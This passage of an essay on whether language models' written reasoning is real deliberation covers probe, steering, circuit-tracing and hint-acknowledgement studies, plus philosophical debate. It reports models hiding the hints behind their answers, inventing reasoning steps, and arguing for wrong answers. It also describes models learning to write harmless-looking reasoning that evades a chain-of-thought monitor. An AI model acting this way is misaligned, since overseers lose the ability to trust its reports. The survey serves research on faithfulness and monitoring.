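| Sports | 78% → 89% | 0.956 | 80% → 87% | 0.961 |

For both models, answers to logic questions were the hardest to predict in advance. Gemma also gained most from written reasoning on these questions, which is consistent with the theory of serial problems.

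Steering switched answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. After some switches, the chain of thought contained a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. After others, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested.

### Why predictable does not mean decided

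A probe can predict a choice without detecting a decision, because the prompt may already show which choice is right. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe that detects the mismatch can predict that a competent model will not call the tool. The network has then represented a reason for the choice but may not yet have used it. Cox and colleagues similarly think their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", that determine the answer in context.

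One way to check whether a model has settled on an answer before it reasons is to compare a probe on its activations with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026) made this comparison in *Why2Speak* for Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.66, barely more than the classifier's 0.63. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the choice was already readable at the prompt, with a score of 0.997.

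Some choices of action therefore seem to form during the reasoning. But the score could also be 0.98 simply because the chain may by then have stated what the model is going to do. Mendi and Bent also replaced parts of the reasoning with filler and found that the content had a modest effect on the choice.

The prompt cannot explain every case in which a probe predicts the answer early. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3-8B throughout its reasoning on MMLU questions. When the model eventually got a question wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%. The probe also performed well above its baseline before the chain of thought had mentioned any answer option.

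Other experiments by Han and colleagues show how a probe can mislead. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and looked at the token just before the chain first named a wrong candidate. At that position, a probe trained to predict the name about to appear was right 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In an exploratory test, copying activations from just before one candidate's name to just before another's changed which name came next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%. A strong probe reading in the middle of a chain may therefore reflect the next word instead of the model's conclusion.

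Even a perfect prediction of a model's eventual answer does not show what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning and respond immediately. Before Qwen 2.5 7B wrote any reasoning about anachronisms, the probe could rank its eventual answers perfectly. Yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 87%, so its immediate answers must have differed from its later ones on at least 12% of the questions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also distinguishes between predicting a model's eventual answer and knowing what it would answer immediately.

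In the calculations this 2026 paper examines, the answer a model gave when asked directly usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of its reasoning. Garcia likewise forced an answer after each step of a solution. Accuracy was about 5% of its final level after the earliest steps and rose as the steps accumulated.

In the tool experiments, the probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end in a little over 80% of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues present this as strong agreement, but if a model used a tool about half the time, two unrelated readings would agree in about half of cases. Where the reading changed, the probe may have made an error in some cases, and the reasoning may have reversed the model's choice in others.

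The steering results have a similar gap, because neither experiment changed only the early state and then let the reasoning run undisturbed. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout everything it wrote. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, and acknowledge that this may have biased the final words directly. The results show that the direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began.

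One comparison suggests that the reasoning affects the choice. The strongest steering towards using a tool switched 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices on one test set when the model reasoned, and 29% when it answered directly. If the early state had fixed the choice and the written reasoning had no effect on it, reasoning should not have made the model easier to steer. The steering may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote, which then changed its choice. But it also acted on many more tokens when the model reasoned, so the comparison is not conclusive.

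### Tracing the calculation

Circuit tracing goes further than a probe by following how one internal signal contributes to the next. Researchers build a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with components called features that stand for recognisable things such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". They then draw a graph of which features led to a particular output token, and test it by suppressing or adding features in the real network.

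Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote similar-looking working but differed in its internal computation. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers' graph of that computation included the step it wrote down, finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its working described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

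In the third case, the cosine problem required the model to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 and 5 to 0.8, which it then presented as the value of the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

The model made up the mathematical step it wrote, choosing it for the answer it would lead to. This is a kind of means-end calculation, but the text describes a different one. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used probes before the reasoning began to predict when a model would defend a hinted answer in this way.

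Claude also planned ahead when writing verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it activated the idea of "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model did this without a chain of thought, so a network can plan for an outcome several words ahead and adjust what it writes to reach it without writing out the plan.

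These examples are hand-picked, and the method captures only part of the network's computation, so a calculation missing from the graph could still have taken place. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that the analysis takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, while a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes a more manageable version that traces only selected tokens in each sentence of reasoning.

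### First inclinations

A person can have an early preference and still deliberate. Someone may lean towards accepting a job offer as soon as it arrives, and a friend might correctly predict that they will accept. They may still spend the weekend working out the commute and the rent. If they would have turned the job down had the rent been too high, their deliberation mattered, even though it did not change their preference.

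For a language model too, the third condition depends on whether the early preference would change if the reasoning went against it. Cox and colleagues have some evidence that it can. In the anachronism task, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer usually stayed the same. But when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time.

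A model that yields too easily to the replacement reasoning is also deliberating poorly, since that reasoning was wrong. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with good grounds for its first answer may do better to write less and to discount later arguments against it. This saves effort when the first answer is right, but leads the model to defend a mistake when it is wrong.

A sharper test would combine a probe with outcome devaluation. Researchers could select cases in which the probe strongly predicts one choice before the reasoning starts, such as a shopping agent about to buy noodles rather than rice. Partway through the reasoning, the user would tell the agent that the noodles had made them ill. In some runs the agent could go on reasoning, and in others it would have to choose at once. If it switched to rice mainly when it could go on reasoning, the early preference was an inclination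 that deliberation could overturn. If it kept buying noodles either way, and could still report that they had made the user ill, the preference would look much more like a habit.

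## What the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can change a model's answer and still leave out an important reason for it. Researchers therefore need to test separately how much the written steps affect the answer (causal contribution) and how closely they match the process that produced the answer (faithfulness).

Suppose a hiring agent writes a comparison of two candidates and picks the one who comes out ahead. If changing the comparison would change the choice, the comparison contributes to the choice. But it may still be incomplete. The agent may have looked harder for strengths in one candidate because the manager had praised that person, and never written this down. An explanation can also be accurate without affecting the answer, as when a model answers "B" and only afterwards writes that it picked B because the user suggested it.

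*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and notes that written steps can contribute to an answer even when the text omits other relevant steps. Some researchers define "faithfulness" more narrowly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps instead of bypassing them. The hiring agent's reasoning is faithful by that definition, because the manager's praise affected the answer through the written comparison, but unfaithful by the broader one, because the comparison omits the praise. Part of the dispute over the experiments below comes from this difference in definitions.

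### Adding a hint to the question

It is hard to check an explanation without knowing the real cause of an answer. Researchers get around this by supplying a cause themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, often a wrong one.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
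4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If a model switches from B to C after reading that a professor favours C, the hint probably caused the switch. But a model can also change its answer for unrelated reasons and pick C by chance, and the test then wrongly counts the unmentioned hint as an omission.

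Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put solved examples in the prompt with the correct option always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position. When the position led them to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option.

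In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged in their written reasoning the hints they used to answer questions. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, some placed it in what looked like data about the question, and some stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. When the models used a hint, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

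The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also noted that the models didn't need written reasoning to answer these questions. On a task that required it, they might have had to write down the information they were using.

### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted wrong option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

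Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models judged the cases where it found none. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
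|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases Claude did not judge that their answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an influence without reporting it as a reason. For example, it can note that an expert favours C and then present a technical argument for C as though that argument had decided its answer.

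Studies report very different rates of acknowledging hints for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. So no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is, but the studies all found that even reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer.

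Readers who see only the final answer miss much more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used them in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers. But the search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought may contain without referring to the hint. The true share of cases with no acknowledgement anywhere could be higher than 11.8%.

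### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers does not directly reward a model for reporting what influenced it. It could still encourage such reporting indirectly, by making the model rely more on its written steps. Anthropic tested this by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which Claude acknowledged hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

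In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued that the wrong answer was correct. In one example, a model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, is given a hint pointing to fish, and argues at length that fish is the answer.

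Other kinds of reward may discourage disclosure more directly. Many developers train models with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses. Chua and Evans report evidence that this makes responses less faithful. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

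These results describe what models write about an influence but don't show how the influence works. A model trained to follow hints may no longer weigh the options, or it may still weigh them but with a strong bias towards the hinted one.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Hints are artificial, since few users add a false answer key to their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour without hints. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether one film was released later than another, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation. Only one film can be the later release, so one answer has to be "yes" and the other "no".

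In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no", as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered "yes" for the same reason, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the researchers give, its reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

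Each argument looks reasonable on its own. Together they suggest that the model tended towards "no" and used whichever standard supported it.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of that type, and its errors on the pair went in that direction.

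| Model | Written reasoning | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompted | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Prompted | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trained | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | Trained | 0.04% |

The figure for Claude with thinking on represents two pairs. Earlier versions of the study reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, but the rates fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

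In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only visible change was in the facts the model cited, so swapping the names might have led it to recall different facts. But recall cannot explain the pairs that used the same facts with a different argument, which typically made up 18% of a model's unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

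The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects a hidden influence only when the influence is strong enough to make a model contradict itself. A model that answers both questions correctly passes even if its reasoning doesn't describe how it reached the answers.

Reasoning can also overstate the work behind an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then ruled out every larger n, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in its text. The conclusion was correct, but the same model identified the step as invalid when the researchers showed it the step in a new conversation.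 For all three developers tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary one.

### Is an omission just compression?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who run hint experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network does many calculations in parallel, and a short text can describe only some of them, so a hint may be left out as a form of compression. They conclude that the omission alone doesn't prove a chain of thought is unfaithful, though they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

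The researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models. At least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switch in the answer did not mention the hint. They then replaced these chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The text was contributing to those answers even though it omitted the hint.

Next, they sampled many chains for each question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one out of a given number would acknowledge the hint. For the small model Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and hardly rose for hints hidden in data tags or marked with black squares.

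The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it describes 16 attempts and not one longer explanation. If each chain has an independent chance p of mentioning the hint, then:

chance that at least one of 16 mentions it = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is about 90%. A user normally sees one chain, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the different curves for different hints point to compression, since occasional faithfulness would produce similar growth for every hint. But the curves would also differ if the chance of a mention varied from hint to hint. At 0.5% per chain, the chance after 16 attempts is only about 8%, so the curve looks flat. The experiment shows that the models could put the professor's opinion into words, but not that compression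 explains each chain that left it out.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Suppose a hint points to option C. The model writes one chain without the hint ("old") and another with it ("new"), and the new chain doesn't mention the hint. The researchers then combine prompts and chains and measure the probability of C:

direct effect = P(C with hint and old chain) − P(C with no hint and old chain)

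indirect effect = P(C with no hint and new chain) − P(C with no hint and old chain)

If the probability of C is 10% with no hint and the old chain, 30% when only the hint is added, and 35% when only the chain is replaced, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The unmentioned hint had changed the answer by changing the reasoning. With the data tags, the direct effect was usually larger. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, meaning the new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

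Reasoning that omits a hint is therefore not always an idle addition to a settled answer, but it may still mislead its reader. A one-sided argument for C, written because of the hint, would also make C more likely, which would be an indirect effect of the hint. The long case for fish might be such an argument. It would be faithful under the narrow definition, which considers only the route of the influence, but not under the broader one, because it presents C as the result of an impartial comparison.

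Compression also explains small omissions better than large ones. Barez and colleagues accept that a useful explanation need not match every internal computation, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. But the hint test selects cases in which the model gave a different answer without the hint. An explanation that runs to several paragraphs and omits the deciding factor is a poor summary of the process.

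Another reply is that a chain of thought isn't meant as a report. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view of Levy and colleagues that it is better seen as an "externalized computational state", meaning intermediate results that the model keeps in text for later use. Rough working can be essential to a calculation even if it doesn't record why someone chose one method over another. On this view, omissions make the text a poor explanation but not necessarily poor reasoning.

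### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found similar omissions in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Similarly, the models in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues favoured a position and gave other reasons.

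Nisbett and Wilson also recount an experiment that resembles a hint test. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many people soon tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. Most did not mention the hint when explaining how they thought of this. They had still worked out what to do, so an influence that people fail to report can prompt reasoning as well as replace it.

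In experiments on choice blindness, people explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had been handed, and some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. Psychologists use the term confabulation for inventing such reasons without intending to deceive.

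These experiments undermine the assumption that people's explanations are a reliable guide to how they chose, but few people would conclude from them that humans never deliberate. Someone who compares rents and journey times before choosing a flat is deliberating, even if the sunshine during the viewing also swayed them without their knowing it.

Language models can give similarly unreliable explanations after the fact. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

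Unlike the participants in these studies, who explained a choice after making it, a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to produce that answer. Even an invented reason can therefore influence the answer. This makes the chain of thought more relevant to deliberation than an interview afterwards would be, but it also lets a false justification do more damage.

### Omissions and the four conditions

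The first two conditions for deliberative control concern what a model chooses, so neither an incomplete explanation nor a good one shows whether the model meets them. A shopping agent might write that it picked rice because the noodles had made the user ill, when it would have picked whichever product came first on the page. Researchers can test this by changing the order of the products and by removing the illness from the prompt.

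The third condition requires the weighing of options to affect the choice, so whether a model meets it depends on how the unmentioned influence acts. If a hint fixes the answer directly, and the answer would have been the same whatever the comparison contained, the model fails the condition. If the hint biases the comparison and the comparison then determines the answer, the model meets the condition but deliberates badly. A hint test that records only whether the model acknowledges the hint cannot distinguish these cases. To do so, researchers need to measure the hint's indirect effect through the comparison, or alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

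The paired questions are more direct evidence of failure. Gemini changed its standard for "south of" from one question to the other and answered "no" to both, so the answer seems to have shaped the comparison instead of resulting from it. Such pairs show that this failure can happen in ordinary use, but they were rare in the reasoning models, so they don't show that it is typical.

An unmentioned influence can also affect how much a model deliberates, which is the subject of the fourth condition. Cornish and Rogers (2025) found in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. Yet it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint. Checking less may be sensible when a hint supports the answer, but someone reading the reasoning would see only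 that the model seemed confident.

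## Whether written reasoning counts as deliberation

Written reasoning steps often change a model's answer, even when they omit what prompted that answer. Whether this effect makes the steps deliberation depends partly on what deliberation is, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

The argument that reasoning models deliberate has three premises:

1. Deliberation is a process in which considering the options shapes the choice.
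2. On hard problems, a reasoning model considers options in writing, and this shapes its answer.
3. It does not matter what the process is made of, as long as it works in this way.

If all three are true, reasoning models deliberate on hard problems. Critics reply that the steps are patterns retrieved from training data, that the meaning of the steps does not affect the answer, or that the model does not use them as reasons.

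### Reasoning as behaviour

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend a view close to the third premise. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a model has this ability if it imitates how people think through a problem and corrects itself as it goes, so they count the imitation as reasoning. They consider understanding useful but optional. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use shortcuts without grasping the principles behind them.

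Kempt and Lavie are responding to critics such as Felin and Holweg, who argue that people reason from causal theories, which let them rule out some claims as impossible, whereas a language model has only statistical patterns. Kempt and Lavie accept that models lack common sense and experience of the world, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. But they point out that most people do not devise theories as Newton did either, and that ordinary expectations also come largely from experience.

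Their definition is too broad to settle whether models deliberate. A model that immediately gives the right product has also solved a problem, perhaps with a response fixed in training. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that models consider options in writing and that this affects the answer.

The clearest evidence that written steps shape answers comes from long calculations, where replacing the steps with filler can reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. But those steps work out a result without comparing options. Everyday choices involve comparing options, but a model can often make them without written steps. Planning many moves ahead should require both comparing options and writing out steps. The resampling experiments offer some evidence of this, since sentences that set out a plan had more influence than calculations did.

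OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck goes further than Kempt and Lavie, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He was referring to a proof that an OpenAI model produced in May 2026 for the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Bubeck said anyone could look at the model's chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model, so readers cannot check how the original text led to the proof. The proof is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than of how it reasons.

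### Approximate retrieval

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized what researchers know for the magazine. She said that written reasoning improves results, that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it is useless enough to remove. On the last point, the article cites work by Weiyan Shi and others, who found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

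People on both sides could accept Mitchell's summary. The remaining steps did have an effect, and a person's notes on a difficult decision also contain lines that don't affect the outcome.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is more sceptical and argues that models perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model stitches together text that resembles solutions in its training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Kambhampati calls the written steps "mumblings", like words people mutter to jog their memory. They make a useful continuation more likely, and their meaning barely matters. Kambhampati also argues that, given how developers train language models, describing a procedure before giving the solution should be harder than just guessing the solution.

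On long lists in the rearrangement task, though, small transformers did no better than guessing unless they wrote out the intermediate results. There are far too many such lists for the training data to have contained most of the answers. Each step may have been a familiar pattern, but the model had to combine the steps to get a result it had never seen. The content of the steps also mattered, because replacing them with filler did not work.

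This does not show that large models work the same way on ordinary questions. When models reverted to the famous Fibonacci solution in a puzzle about infertile rabbits, they seemed to be retrieving a familiar answer. Retrieval may explain much, but not all, of what models write.

A broader version of the argument is that language models only predict the next token, so they cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. It also leaves out later training, which rewards models for things other than predicting text. Kambhampati's argument is more careful, because it also relies on experiments with the written steps.

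### Whether the meaning does any work

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling chain-of-thought tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces". They ask whether the text leads logically to the solution or only makes some next tokens more likely than others, not whether it resembles human reasoning.

Their best-known evidence is that small models trained on search records from the wrong mazes solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the right records. They report a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models, which they trained to answer questions by breaking them into smaller ones whose answers a program could check. Both training sets had correct final answers, but one had incorrect steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better, and those trained on correct steps often wrote incorrect steps before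 reaching the right answer.

These experiments show that steps can help without having the right meaning, but meaning may still matter in other cases. A model trained on steps unrelated to the answer will probably learn to ignore their meaning. But in models with ordinary training, changing one number in a step often changes the answer to a hard problem.

Another experiment challenges the idea that the length of a chain of thought measures effort. A transformer trained on complicated mazes received "mazes" with no walls near the start or the goal, which a standard search could solve with very little work. It often wrote extremely long search records, in many cases until it ran out of space, and failed to find the path. A person deliberating this way would spend the most effort where it was least needed, which counts against the fourth condition for deliberative control. However, the model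 was small and the kind of problem was unfamiliar to it, and some recent large models do match effort to difficulty.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating "aha" as a sign of insight. They say a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, since the next forward pass differs only in having one more token to read. But a model's activations can reflect a mistake before it writes "aha", just as they can reflect its upcoming answer. When DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself on the Python question, for example, the probe's prediction changed too. The word "aha" alone is weak evidence of a change in internal state, because models also learn to write it from human text.

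In a study of people who could not check a model's answers themselves, seeing the model's reasoning or a summary of it made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of a related danger, that researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead themselves about what it does.

As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model to add helpful text to its own prompt. For a given task, there may be some extra text that satisfies:

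P(correct solution | task + extra text) > P(correct solution | task alone)

This formula does not require the extra text to make sense to people, but it is compatible with deliberation. If an agent writes that the noodles made the user ill, and this makes it more likely to buy rice, the sentence is extra text that raises the chance of a good choice. The formula does not specify whether the text works because of what it means. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative, but they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model itself.

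### Valid steps and valid reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which researchers need evidence that a model's intermediate steps are correct before they say it reasons. A right answer is not enough, because a model can reach it through a shortcut. Where possible, a program should check the steps, for instance by redoing the arithmetic, testing a formal proof or repeating an agent's tool calls. This standard differs from faithfulness, which requires the chain to describe how the model reached its answer. A sound argument may not do that, and a faithful description may show that the model reasoned badly.

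Validity is a good measure of how well a system reasons, but too strict a test of whether it reasons at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that irrational thinking is still thinking. They give the example of a mathematics teacher who finds a mistaken inference in a pupil's homework but does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

Correct steps are not sufficient for deliberation either. A model could write a flawless comparison of two flats, then choose the one listed first. In deliberation, the choice depends on how well the considerations support it. If researchers replaced a good argument for the cheaper flat with a bad one, a model that reasons well should detect the flaw and become less likely to choose that flat. A model that chooses it either way may not be using the argument.

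This test is also easier to apply to everyday decisions than validity. A program can check whether a journey takes 40 minutes, but it cannot prove that a shorter one is worth a higher rent.

### Taking something as a reason

The philosopher Paul Boghossian has proposed a condition on inference, known as the Taking Condition, that would rule out mere association. As quoted in *Who is a Reasoner?*, it requires a person who infers one thing from another to judge the conclusion true because they take the premise to support it.

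Suppose someone thinks "the noodles made her ill" and then "I'll buy rice". If the first thought merely brings the second to mind, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, the person has not inferred anything. To satisfy the condition, they must treat the illness as a reason not to buy the noodles, and choose rice for that reason. Boghossian links this to responsibility, since we criticise people for drawing bad conclusions but not for what a word reminds them of.

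Whether a language model could meet this condition depends on what "taking" involves. Boghossian says taking does not have to be a thought about one's own thoughts, but he limits his account to reasoning that is conscious, voluntary and done by the person as a whole. The condition also applies to beliefs, so Millière and Buckner point out that language models cannot reason in this sense if they have no beliefs.

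A weaker version of the condition would require only that the model register whether its premises support its conclusion, and that this affect what it concludes. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tests the first half of this with an experiment in which reasoning models judged whether solutions other than their own were valid. The researchers trained probes on cases the model had judged correctly, to predict from its activations whether a solution's reasoning was valid. They then applied the probes to misjudged solutions that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. As the model worked through these solutions, the probes' output tended to drift towards "valid", in line with the solutions' correct answers.

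So the models seem to represent whether an argument is sound, but a correct answer can override that representation. The experiment tested how models judge finished solutions, and the result may not hold when they write their own. At least one case suggests that it can, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise the unsupported step in its competition proof as invalid but had not used that ability when writing the proof.

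People make similar mistakes. For example, someone might argue that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and that language models show the same bias. Someone who accepts the argument about roses may sincerely take the premises to support the conclusion, and so meet Boghossian's condition. But they may see that support only because they already believed the conclusion.

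*Who is a Reasoner?* argues that people also reason without being aware of what they take to support their conclusions. In one experiment, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head. The infants later used their own heads to do this if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been occupied. It is natural to say that they inferred that someone with free hands must have had a reason for not using them, although infants of that age could hardly have put this into words.

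In another example, from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza loses their appetite after one and decides that the pizza is bad. Without realising it, they are responding to its saltiness, its greasy look and some arguments against eating meat. If the pizza had been less salty or the arguments less convincing, they would have disliked it less. As in a devaluation test, we can find out whether something is a reason for a choice by changing it and seeing whether the choice changes too.

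Boghossian could reply that these cases are interesting but belong to a different subject. The paper answers that psychologists use one concept of reasoning for both kinds of case, and that a theory covering only the conscious kind explains less. If that is right, a model's lack of conscious awareness would not by itself show that it does not reason.

### Less demanding accounts

Other philosophers try to distinguish inference from association by the kind of computation involved. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular content and those that do not. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are about.

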